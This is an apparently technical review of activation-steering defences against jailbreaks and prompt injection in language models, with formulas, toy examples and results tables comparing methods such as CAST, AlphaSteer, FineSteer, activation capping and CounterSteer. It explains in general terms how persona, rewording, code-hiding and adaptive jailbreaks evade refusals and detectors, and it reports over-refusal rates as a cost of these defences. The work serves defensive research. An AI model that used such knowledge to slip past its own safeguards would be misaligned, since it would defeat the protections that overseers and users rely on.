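Zou and colleagues concluded from their two attacks that Vicuna-13B still recognised harmful requests and complied for some other reason. Ball and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They had ChatGPT make each harmful request harmless while keeping as many of its words as possible, and used the difference between the mean activations on the harmful and harmless requests as a harmfulness vector. In most of the models, effective jailbreaks clearly lowered the cosine similarity between this vector and the activation at the end of the user's turn.

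*JailbreakLens* (2024) supports Ball and colleagues' view. It concludes that different jailbreaks all work mainly by making the model treat a harmful prompt as safe, though they differ in how well they do this in roughly the last ten layers.

Ball and colleagues tested whether this matters for steering by removing the harmfulness component from each jailbreak vector and repeating their experiment. The table shows the average share of jailbreaks that still succeeded.

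| Model | Full jailbreak vector | Harmfulness component removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT-7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

In the first three models, the vectors lost much of their effect, so the component along the harmfulness vector evidently matters. In MPT-7B it hardly mattered. A larger fall in the harmfulness signal also didn't make a jailbreak more successful. In Qwen, a jailbreak that has the model play an evil confidant lowered the signal relatively little but worked on 96% of requests. Ball and colleagues accept that lowering the harmfulness signal can't be the only way jailbreaks work.

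Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things, and both findings can be true of the same model. Suppose harmful requests normally score 5 on a harmfulness direction and harmless ones score −5, and a jailbreak changes these scores to 2 and −2. A classifier that divides them at zero is still always right, which is the kind of result Zou and colleagues report. But the harmful requests score as less harmful than before, which is what Ball and colleagues report.

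Where the activations are read also matters, because harmfulness shows mostly at the end of the request and refusal mostly at the markers after it. When Zhao and colleagues deleted those markers, Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96% to 59%, so many of its refusals seem to depend on processing there. Ball and colleagues read the activations at the marker that ends the user's turn, according to the 2024 version of their paper. Zhao and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and harmless requests may have similar activations at that marker simply because the model is about to answer both.

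Ball and colleagues checked their harmfulness vector by adding it to harmless requests, which the models then refused. But Zhao and colleagues produced refusals with both a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, so this check doesn't show which of the two the vector represents. A more informative check used a second harmfulness vector, averaged over all the tokens of the request. Jailbreaks still lowered the harmfulness signal, but by less than with the first vector in every model except MPT-7B. We would expect this if the original measurement mixed harmfulness with refusal and some jailbreaks reduce both.

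### Different jailbreaks, different signals

Jailbreaks also differ in how they change the prompt. Both attacks that Zou and colleagues used leave the words of the request unchanged, so the harm remains explicit. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared three attacks that alter the prompt in very different ways. It measured harmfulness and refusal separately in Llama-3.1-8B, at the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified.

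| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Present | Suppressed |
| PAIR, which rewords the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in program code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The persona attack fits Zou and colleagues' account, while the other two attacks are closer to Ball and colleagues'. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between persuasive rewording and other jailbreaks.

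The model complied with PAIR prompts even though its refusal signal was present, so that signal can't be the only thing that determines whether the model answers. The pattern comes from layer 27, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are especially distinct. Around layer 12 they largely coincide, and a researcher measuring there could easily mistake one for the other. Ball and colleagues measured at middle layers, although in different models.

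Whether a vector can help depends on the type of jailbreak. If the model's activations correctly represent the request as harmful but the model fails to refuse, the sign-dependent operator strengthens that representation. If rewording has moved the activations to the harmless side, the same operator pushes them further toward harmless and helps the attacker. Plain addition can still work in that case, but it also makes the model treat harmless requests with similar activations as harmful.

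### Steering just before the answer

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, measured both positions in the same prompts, which avoids many of these differences between studies. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic and in the same form, and placed both in four role-play prompts, such as a military intelligence briefing. For each position they calculated

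$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

where $r$ is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and $\delta$ is the same difference with role-play. A score of 1 means that the original distinction is as strong as before, and 0 means that none of it remains along that direction.

In three models, when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the distinction was present in the request but had nearly disappeared by the start of the reply. The score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 over the markers that introduce the reply. When the model still refused, the score over those markers was 0.26 to 0.30.

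This supports the idea that a model can recognise harm without acting on it, at least under role-play. But the two requests in a pair contain different words, so the activations at those words will differ whether or not the model recognises one request as harmful. A high score over the request is therefore weaker evidence that the model recognised harm than it seems. The second score was also low when the model still refused, so most of the drop came from adding role-play, and the drop alone did not determine whether the model refused.

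To test whether the weakened signal affects behaviour, Chowdhury and colleagues added the missing difference, $r - \delta$, at the markers before the reply. At the best settings, this restored refusal in every case. But they calculated the correction from the same requests they tested it on, so this experiment can't show how well it would work on new ones.

A second experiment used new requests. Chowdhury and colleagues divided the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. For each part, they made a vector by taking the average activation without the part and subtracting the average with it. For prompts with a scenario and closing instructions, adding the scenario's vector reduced the rate of harmful answers in all four models they tested, by 55 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 72 in Gemma-2-9B, 37 in Qwen2.5-7B and 13 in Qwen3-14B.

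The same vector raised Gemma's refusal rate by 75 percentage points on harmful requests and 87 points on the matched harmless ones, so the model refused nearly everything. Llama did better, with rises of 59 and 34 points, but refusing another third of harmless requests would still be unacceptable in most products.

The vectors' effects also depended on the rest of the prompt. When all three parts were present, the persona vector reduced harmful answers by 16 points in Gemma and 4 in Llama, and had almost no effect in either Qwen model. Ball and colleagues' vectors transferred well between complete jailbreaks, but a vector for one part of a jailbreak may do little when the other parts are present.

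Chowdhury and colleagues restored refusals by changing only the few tokens that introduce the reply, so a vector doesn't have to act on every token. Acting on later tokens could still help when a jailbreak hides the harm in the prompt. Chua and colleagues found that harmfulness signals return over the first 32 tokens of the answer, strongly for DAN and PAIR and more weakly for CodeAttack. Part of this signal may reflect the harmful text the model has just written. The refusal signal also returns with DAN and PAIR, but too late to stop the answer. Chua and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to connect the two signals in both the prompt and the reply, instead of adding a vector while it runs.

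## Can steering be confined to the requests that need it?

A vector that always pushes towards refusal also affects harmless requests. For example, the correction for role-play jailbreaks made Gemma-2-9B refuse almost everything. To keep the protection without this side effect, a developer can either apply the vector only when the prompt looks harmful, or leave the steering on all the time and design it to change normal activations very little.

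### Testing the prompt first

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced conditional steering. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector $c$ to test the prompt, and adds an ordinary control vector for refusal, $v$, only if the prompt passes:

$$h \leftarrow h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \cos(h,\ \mathrm{proj}_c h), \qquad f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

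Here $\alpha$ is the coefficient, $\theta$ is a threshold, and $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of the activation along $c$. For the toy activation $(3,4)$ and the condition vector $(1,0)$, that part is $(3,0)$ and $s$ is 0.6. If the threshold were 0.5, the software would add the refusal vector because $s$ is above it. The software tests the prompt once, and if the prompt meets the condition, it adds $v$ for every token of the reply.

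Both vectors come from synthetic contrast data. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues combined each of 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests, with 100 pairs of response openings, one refusing and one complying. This gave 10,000 contrast pairs, such as "Explain dark matter" followed by either "Sorry I can't" or "Sure! Let me".

The data for the condition vector are less well matched. An open-weight model, Mixtral 8x7B, wrote 90 harmful prompts for each of 45 categories of harm, or 4,050 in all. To keep the categories distinct, Lee and colleagues gave it one example from the target category and two from other categories to avoid. They then paired each harmful prompt with a random Alpaca instruction, so the two sides differ in subject and style as well as harmfulness.

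The layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison came from a search over the training data. In Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model based on Llama 3, the best test was whether $s$ at layer 7 fell *below* 0.048. Harmful prompts were therefore less aligned with the "harmful" condition vector than harmless ones were. The vector separates the two sets of training prompts, but its similarity score isn't a measure of harm.

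Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new Alpaca instructions. Three of them show the pattern:

| Model | Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | None | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| | Always on | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| | Conditional | 83.3% | 2.4% |
| Zephyr | None | 35.8% | 0.2% |
| | Always on | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| | Conditional | 88.2% | 6.8% |
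| OLMo | None | 53.1% | 5.2% |
| | Always on | 93.3% | 89.6% |
| | Conditional | 86.2% | 6.0% |

The condition removed nearly all of the false refusals but also some of the protection. Even so, if 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, Hermes with conditional steering would correctly refuse 64 more of the harmful requests than without steering, and wrongly refuse about 139 more of the harmless ones.

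The test also overstates CAST's performance, because the harmless prompts came from the same collection as the training data. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on other kinds of text. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4% and Qwen2.5-7B's from 82.9% to 1.1%. The condition had classified many of the problems as harmful. A developer could add maths, code and other ordinary material to the harmless side of the contrast data, but would have to anticipate what users will ask.

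Lee and colleagues used plain harmful requests rather than jailbreaks, and a jailbreak may disguise a request well enough that it doesn't meet CAST's condition for steering. *HARC* found that some harmfulness signals return only after the model has started to answer, when CAST has already run its test. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) notes that, in general, an attacker who gets past the detector faces the undefended model.

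CAST can also enforce rules about subject matter, which Vogel's car-dealership vector could not. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen category. To test this, Lee and colleagues had a model rewrite everyday instructions to be about sex, legal opinions, hate speech, crime or health. Restricting a model to one category also worked against subjects absent from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. It worked better for hate speech, which is distinctive, than for legal opinions, which overlap with other subjects. A dealership could in principle build a "cars" condition and have the model decline a question about planets.

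### Changing fewer entries

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Antidote*, left out the condition and reduced the number of activation entries that the vector changes. They ran PCA on activations from harmful and harmless prompts, with no jailbreaks in the data, to find a safety direction $d$. A few entries of $d$ were much larger than the rest, so they kept roughly the largest 5% and set the others to zero:

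$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(d \odot m)$$

The mask $m$ has a 1 for each entry to keep and a 0 for each entry to drop, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Suppose $d$ is $(0.8, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1)$, which has length one. Keeping only the largest entry gives $(0.8, 0, 0, 0, 0)$, whose cosine similarity with $d$ is still 0.8. In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a 5% mask keeps about 205 of them.

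Shen and colleagues tested nine models against ten kinds of jailbreak, using 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the defended and original models' answers to ordinary instructions. A win rate of 50% means the defence made no overall difference.

| Model | Attacks blocked, undefended | Attacks blocked, defended | Win rate, defended |
|---|---|---|---|
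| Llama-3-8B | 68.9% | 99.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.1% | 78.0% | 51.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 54.5% | 78.1% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 55.3% | 95.5% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 61.4% | 100% | 53.5% |

The win rates are good evidence that the method leaves everyday answers intact, but ordinary instructions rarely come close to triggering a refusal. Harmless requests that sound dangerous are a harder test. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jailbreak Antidote raised Llama-3.1-8B's false refusal rate from 7.2% to 12.8% on XSTest, a benchmark of such requests, but hardly changed it on OKTest, a similar benchmark.

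It is also unclear how much the mask contributes. At the same coefficient, a masked vector is shorter than the full one, which explains part of its gentler effect on ordinary answers. When Shen and colleagues varied the coefficient in Llama-3.1-8B, changing 5% of the entries gave nearly the same balance of safety and usefulness as changing all of them. Choosing the largest entries usually beat choosing the same number at random, so the mask does pick out the entries that matter most, but it doesn't distinguish one request from another.

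### Learning which activations to leave alone

AlphaSteer, a method from 2025, makes the push depend on the activation without using a threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes a push from each activation:

$$h \leftarrow h + \lambda\,\Delta h, \qquad \Delta b \approx 0 \ \text{ for harmless } b, \qquad \Delta m \approx r \ \text{ for harmful } m$$

Here $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $r$ is a refusal vector. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes how AlphaSteer finds the matrix. AlphaSteer first identifies the null space of the harmless activations, which is the set of directions in which they have no component. It then uses least squares to fit a matrix that acts only on those directions and maps harmful activations close to $r$.

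Suppose harmless requests in a toy model always have a second entry of zero, a typical harmful request gives $(1,2)$, and the refusal vector is $(-1,1)$. The matrix

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $(1,2)$ into $(-1,1)$, so the harmful request receives the full push. It turns the harmless activation $(3,0)$ into $(0,0)$, so that request receives none, however large the coefficient. A request at $(3, 0.2)$ gets a tenth of the full push. The method therefore has no sharp boundary at which steering turns on, and raising the coefficient no longer has to mean more false refusals.

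Real harmless activations probably vary at least slightly in every direction, so AlphaSteer has to rely on the directions in which they vary least. Finding these takes a lot of data. *FineSteer* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaSteer learns from 12,000 general requests. With only 2,000, Llama-3.1-8B answered 60.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 88.0% with the full set. A likely reason is that the model's activations have 4,096 dimensions and 2,000 examples can span at most 2,000 of them, so more than half of the directions would look unused even if other harmless requests use them.

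FineSteer, the method that Weng and colleagues propose, learns what harmful requests have in common instead. The reasoning is that harmful requests are a narrower class than harmless ones, which can be about anything. PCA on the activations of harmful requests gives a small set of directions $V$, and each new request gets a score:

$$s = \frac{\lVert V^{\top}(h-\mu) \rVert^2}{\lVert h-\mu \rVert^2}$$

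where $\mu$ is the average activation of the harmful requests. The score is the share of the activation's squared distance from that average that lies along the directions in $V$. If $V$ contains only the first axis of a toy model and $h-\mu$ is $(4,3)$, the score is $16/25$, or 0.64. Steering is fully on above a threshold that nearly all of the harmful training requests exceed, and it fades quickly below it. If harmless examples are available, they can help to set this boundary.

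FineSteer also adapts the vector to the request. For each harmful training request, Weng and colleagues subtracted the activation with an undesired answer from the activation with a preferred one. They clustered the differences and used each cluster's centre as a prototype vector. A small trained component mixes the prototypes to suit each new request, and another adds a fine correction.

Weng and colleagues compared the methods on seven kinds of jailbreak and on harmless requests. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

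| Method | Attacks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4% | 92.8% | 87% |
| BiPO, always on | 99.0% | 8.4% | 16% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.3% | 88.0% | 91% |
| FineSteer | 98.1% | 90.6% | 89% |

BiPO, the output-optimisation method, blocked the most attacks but made the model nearly useless. FineSteer's lead over AlphaSteer on XSTest is only 2.6 points, or six to seven of the benchmark's 250 safe prompts. Its lead in blocking attacks is larger and comes mostly from encrypted requests, of which it blocked 93% and AlphaSteer 59%.

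Weng and colleagues also tested FineSteer on Qwen2.5-7B with each part removed in turn. Without the condition that decides when to steer, the model still blocked 97% of one difficult type of attack, but its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 34%. With the condition but one fixed vector instead of tailored ones, accuracy was 94% and the model blocked 88% of the attacks. Most of the selectivity therefore came from the condition, and the tailored vectors mainly improved protection.

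*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* presents a method that sets the steering strength separately for each token. It reports a better trade-off than AlphaSteer on three models, and AlphaSteer did especially badly on Qwen2.5-7B. But Weng and colleagues found that AlphaSteer worked well on that same model, blocking 97.4% of attacks while the model still answered 95.7% of the safe prompts. AlphaSteer is complicated, so its results may depend on how each team sets it up.

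### Mapping the assistant's character

In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues approached role-play jailbreaks by looking for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from the helpful assistant character that developers train it to play. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are larger than most models tested in this field.

Almost all of the contrast data were synthetic. Lu and colleagues worked with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, including gamer, oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role and 240 questions shared by all roles. The questions, such as one about people who take credit for others' work, were meant to bring out character. Each model answered every question under every system prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role.

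Lu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to classify each response as fully adopting the role, partly adopting it or ignoring it. They discarded the responses that ignored the role and averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. This produced between 377 and 463 role vectors, depending on the model. For the ordinary assistant, they collected another 1,200 responses to the same questions, some with one of four neutral system prompts and others with no system prompt.

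PCA on the role vectors found much the same main direction in all three models. At one end were characters such as a bard, a ghost and a leviathan, and at the other were an evaluator, a reviewer and a consultant. The ordinary assistant lay close to the second end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as a difference in means:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}$$

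where the second term averages the vectors for full role-play. At the middle layer of each model, its similarity to the main PCA direction was above 0.71. They recommend the difference in means for other models, because nothing guarantees that the first principal component will always represent the same thing.

The jailbreak test of the axis used 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that tells the model to play a character likely to answer it. The questions covered 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful responses between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the questions alone. An automatic judge scored the responses and agreed with a human on 91.6% of a sample of 200.

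Adding the axis to the activations significantly reduced harmful responses and raised refusals only slightly in some models. Usually the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama played an environmental extremist, its advice on opposing polluting businesses changed from sabotage to boycotting them and reporting them to regulators.

The axis measures danger only indirectly, because leaving the usual character makes a harmful one possible but not certain. In a further experiment on Qwen, Lu and colleagues gave the model a role in the first turn of a conversation and asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more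 harmful responses.

Models also moved along the axis without any jailbreak. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed near the assistant end when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

### Activation capping

Adding the axis at full strength to every activation would also change responses that were already in character. Lu and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the activation's component along the axis and corrected only activations that fell below it:

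$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\ 0\big)$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector, $\langle h, v\rangle$ is its dot product with the activation $h$, and $\tau$ is the limit. This is called activation capping, although the limit here is a minimum.

With the vector $(0.6, 0.8)$ from the earlier examples and a limit of 3, the activation $(3,4)$ doesn't change, because its component along the vector is 5 and the minimum in the formula is therefore 0. The activation $(2,1)$ has a component of 2, which is 1 too low, so the formula adds the vector once and gives $(2.6, 1.8)$. The activation $(4,-3)$ has a component of 0, so the formula adds three times the vector and gives $(5.8, -0.6)$. Both corrected activations have a component of 3. By contrast, the sign-dependent operator described earlier moves every activation by the same amount in one direction or the other.

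Capping one layer had little useful effect, so Lu and colleagues capped several adjacent layers at every token. They tried different ranges of layers and four limits, which they chose from the distribution of the components in responses they had already collected. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, with the limit at the 25th percentile, which they note is close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If so, capping must also alter many activations from ordinary conversations, though usually by a small amount.

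With these settings, harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance held up on four capability tests (following instructions, general knowledge, school maths and emotional intelligence), and some scores rose slightly. Capping also helped in a simulated conversation where Llama had drifted so far that it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Without steering, Lu and colleagues measured harmful responses to between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreak prompts, so a 60% reduction would still leave roughly 26% to 35%. The rate could be higher for new jailbreaks, because they chose the layers and limit using prompts from the same jailbreak dataset and the same four capability tests. They did not test capping on Gemma.

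The four capability tests also leave out role-play, the use that capping is most likely to damage. Novelists, game designers and teachers have good reasons to ask models to play characters, and a floor on assistant-like behaviour may make those characters dull or stop the model from playing them at all. The tests don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, either.

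### Better refusals, and steering without a vector

Kwon and colleagues proposed ALTSTEER in August 2026 to change what happens after a model decides to refuse. It has a similar aim to OpenAI's safe-completion training but doesn't change the model's weights. Steering begins when the prompt's cosine similarity with a refusal vector, averaged over all layers, is above zero. The method then combines that vector with a second one for offering alternatives. Each contrast pair for the second vector consists of two refusals of the same harmful request, one with an explanation and a safe suggestion and one with neither.

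The strengths of the two vectors change as the reply grows:

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{refuse}}^{(0)}\left(1-\sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad \lambda_{\text{alt}}(i) = \lambda_{\text{alt}}^{(0)}\left(1+\sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

Here $i$ is the position in the reply and $T$ is the reply's maximum length, 512 tokens. By token 128, the refusal vector has fallen to half its initial strength and the alternative vector has risen to 1.5 times its initial strength. The reply should therefore begin with a refusal and then offer something useful.

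In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of replies to harmful requests that contained a safe alternative rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. XSTest compliance stayed at 93.6% and maths scores barely changed, so the condition was much more selective than CAST's on those tests. But the share of alternatives that contained harmful material also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%. Because the model offered many more alternatives, the share of all replies containing a harmful one rose from about 2% to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B, which already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, gained nothing overall.

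ALTSTEER is unlikely to stop many jailbreaks because it steers only when the model is already inclined to refuse, so a jailbreak that suppresses the refusal signal would keep the steering off. Kwon and colleagues mainly tested it on plain harmful requests. In Llama, it changed refusal rates on the four sets of harmful requests by about one percentage point or less.

TERM, published by Dang and colleagues in November 2026, uses no control vector. It monitors how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens, and compares this with the spread while the model was processing the prompt. If attention stays unusually diffuse during the reply, TERM scales down what one layer adds to the residual stream:

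$$h_{\text{out}} = h_{\text{in}} + \omega R, \qquad -1 \le \omega \le 1$$

where $R$ is the layer's usual contribution. With $\omega$ at 1 the layer works normally, at 0 it adds nothing, and at −1 the software subtracts the contribution instead of adding it.

In Llama-3.1-8B, TERM raised the share of attacks blocked from 38.1% to 97.0% and lowered the average false refusal rate on XSTest and OKTest from 5.6% to 1.4%. Removing the comparison with the prompt raised false refusals to 77.8%, and removing negative values of $\omega$ reduced the share of attacks blocked to 41.7%.

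The reason this works is unclear. Dang and colleagues stress that diffuse attention isn't a label for harm, and reversing a layer's contribution has no obvious connection with refusing. But they found that TERM moved activations towards a refusal direction on harmful prompts and away from it on harmless ones. The benefit varied widely between models. The share of attacks blocked rose only from 66.7% to 68.4% in Qwen3-8B, and false refusals rose from 8.7% to 11.7% in Gemma3-4B. Dang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work.

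### Comparing the methods

The table gives each method's effect as a change from the unsteered model. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B unless another model is named.

| Method | When it steers | Data needed | Protection | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | The prompt passes a similarity test | 4,050 harmful prompts, as many harmless ones, and 10,000 refusal pairs | Plain harmful requests refused: 19% to 83% (Hermes 2 Pro) | Everyday instructions: 1.0% to 2.4% (Hermes 2 Pro) |
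| Jailbreak Antidote | Always, on about 5% of entries | Harmful and harmless prompts | Ten attacks blocked: 63% to 78% | XSTest: 7.2% to 12.8% |
| AlphaSteer | In proportion to what harmless activations lack | Harmful prompts and 12,000 harmless ones | Seven attacks blocked: 49% to 91% | XSTest: 7.2% to 12.0% |
| FineSteer | The activation resembles those of harmful requests | Harmful requests with good and bad answers | Seven attacks blocked: 49% to 98% | XSTest: 7.2% to 9.4% |
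| Activation capping | The component along the Assistant Axis is too low | 1,200 responses for each of 275 roles and for the assistant | Harmful responses to persona jailbreaks cut by nearly 60% (Qwen 3 32B, Llama 3.3 70B) | Not measured directly |
| ALTSTEER | The model is already inclined to refuse | Refused and answered harmful prompts, and two styles of refusal | Safe alternatives offered: 22% to 61% | XSTest: unchanged at 6.4% |
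| TERM | Attention stays unusually diffuse | No contrast pairs | Seven attacks blocked: 38% to 97% | XSTest and OKTest: 5.6% to 1.4% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the test sets, attacks and judges differ. CAST and ALTSTEER were tested on plain requests, capping only on persona jailbreaks, and the other methods on mixtures of attacks. Results can differ even for the same method. Weng and colleagues and Dang and colleagues both tested CAST on Llama-3.1-8B against seven attacks, six of which have the same names. Weng and colleagues found that it blocked 83.1% on average, while Dang and colleagues found 63.4%. On encrypted requests, the figures were 67% and 0%.

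Much of the disagreement between the papers must come from their tests, because their results also differ for the same model with no defence. Undefended Qwen2.5-7B blocked 25% of AIM attacks in one paper and 92% in the other. A difference of ten or twenty points between methods tested in separate papers is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Comparisons within a paper avoid this problem, but the researchers are usually testing their own method against others, and their tests on harmless requests can miss serious damage. In Dang and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5-7B, AdaSteer, which adjusts the strength of steering to each input, came second to TERM, blocking 91.7% of attacks with 8.9% false refusals. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, AdaSteer cut the same model's accuracy on school maths problems from 82.9% to 7.4%.

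## Does the protection hold against attackers who adapt, and how does it compare with other defences?

Ball and colleagues tested their jailbreak vectors on attacks that had already worked on the undefended model. This is a reasonable way to check whether a vector has any effect, but a real attacker whose old jailbreak fails will change it and try again. An adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, is therefore a much harder test.

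### Why a fixed list of jailbreaks says little

In the earlier toy model, the control vector stopped a jailbreak that lowered the refusal component by 1.5 but not one that lowered it by 2.5. The defence would get a perfect score on a list of jailbreaks like the first, but an attacker who knows about the vector looks for one like the second. An attacker who runs an automated search on the steered model doesn't need to know that the vector exists, because the results that guide the search already include the vector's effect.

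In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. When they adjusted their attacks to each defence and used a great deal of computing power, most of the rates rose above 90%. The automated attacks all repeatedly propose prompts, score the results and use the scores to propose better prompts. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human contestants in a competition with over 500 participants collectively succeeded every time.

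None of the twelve defences adds a control vector while the model runs, so these results don't measure how well steering resists adaptive attacks. They do show that a low success rate for known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will withstand attackers who adapt. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it would be. A defence that only makes attacks harder counts as a failure by this standard, though it could still be useful to a company.

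### A steering defence trained on simulated jailbreaks

Steering defences that learn from known jailbreaks have a similar problem. In *Steering Beyond the Support*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained AlphaSteer on Mistral-7B with optimised suffixes as the only jailbreak examples. The attack success rate was 8.8% for suffixes but averaged 32.3% for five kinds of attack missing from the training data. Training on all six kinds lowered the average to 5.9%. StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that scores how specific and harmful an answer is, produced these figures.

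Their own method, published in May 2026, uses no jailbreaks in training. It starts from the activations of plain harmful requests that the model refuses. It then searches for directions that, when added at an early layer, cause large, consistent changes at a later layer. Many of these directions make the model comply. For Mistral, an average of 154 of the 256 directions found produced a harmful answer to a given request. Training uses the altered activations to represent jailbreaks that nobody has written yet.

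Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the directions to produce activations that the current defence corrects poorly. The second trains a small neural network to correct them. The network gives each activation a score $f(h)$, which is higher for activations that lead to refusals, and steering moves the activation uphill in several steps:

$$h \leftarrow h + \eta\,\nabla f(h)$$

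Here $\nabla f(h)$ points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the step size. As with AlphaSteer, the push depends on the activation. Training makes the score almost flat around harmless activations, so steering barely moves them, and steep around the simulated jailbreaks.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of attack, including optimised suffixes, automated rewording and long templates. They also measured false refusals on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell below shows the average attack success rate, followed by the false refusal rate.

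| Defence | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% / 7.4% | 59.7% / 1.7% | 33.3% / 4.6% |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4% / 24.4% | 5.9% / 25.6% | 4.5% / 25.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9% / 49.0% | 5.4% / 83.3% | 5.7% / 35.5% |
| Simulated jailbreaks | 4.0% / 16.6% | 5.3% / 20.7% | 4.5% / 23.3% |

The three defences stopped attacks about equally well. For Mistral, AlphaSteer's figures are from the version trained on all six kinds of attack, so it is impressive that the control vector defence matched it without training on any jailbreaks. Its lower false refusal rates are less impressive, because 500 of its training prompts came from OR-Bench, the benchmark used to measure those rates. Even with that advantage, the defended Mistral refused a fifth of the benchmark's harmless requests.

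Chen and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on Mistral using optimised suffixes. The attack success rate was 63.3% without the defence and 7.1% with it. When they optimised the suffixes against the defended model, the rate rose to 12.6%. A steering-aware version, which also searched for inputs that the defence would correct only weakly, reached 15.5%. This is more than double the 7.1% rate, but about a quarter of the undefended rate.

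This result is encouraging, but it covers one model and one kind of attack. The search relied on gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Nasr and colleagues consider such searches unreliable on language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text, so a stronger attacker could well exceed 15.5%.

### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

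Another control vector has been tested against a wider range of adaptive attacks, but on a related problem, indirect prompt injection. In this attack, an assistant that reads web pages or emails follows an instruction hidden in one of them as if the user had given it. The attacker is not the user and controls only the text that the assistant retrieves.

In *CounterSteer*, a Microsoft paper published in September, Russinovich (2026) looked for a direction that makes a model treat retrieved text as an instruction. The direction is the difference in means between the two sides of contrast pairs that differ only in whether the model follows the embedded instruction. It then has to pass a causal test, in which subtracting it must make the model follow fewer hidden instructions and adding it should make the model follow more. Most candidates failed at some stage. Two of them separated attacks from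 ordinary text cleanly but, as with some other good detectors, had no causal effect on the model's behaviour.

CounterSteer subtracts the direction $\hat d$ only at the tokens of retrieved content, while the model is reading them, and then restores the activation's original length:

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert\,\frac{h - \alpha\sigma\hat d}{\lVert h - \alpha\sigma\hat d\rVert}$$

The coefficient is $\alpha$, and $\sigma$ is how much activations typically vary along the direction. If $h$ is $(3,4)$ and the subtraction removes $(3,0)$, the remainder is $(0,4)$, which the formula rescales to $(0,5)$ to restore the original length of 5. Steering is always on for retrieved content, so there is no detector for an attacker to fool. It is not applied to the user's own words.

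On AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, the attack success rate across five open-weight models fell from 10–49% to 0.6–7.9%. The models still completed 93–100% as many ordinary tasks as before, although performance sometimes dropped more on tasks that required reasoning about the steered content.

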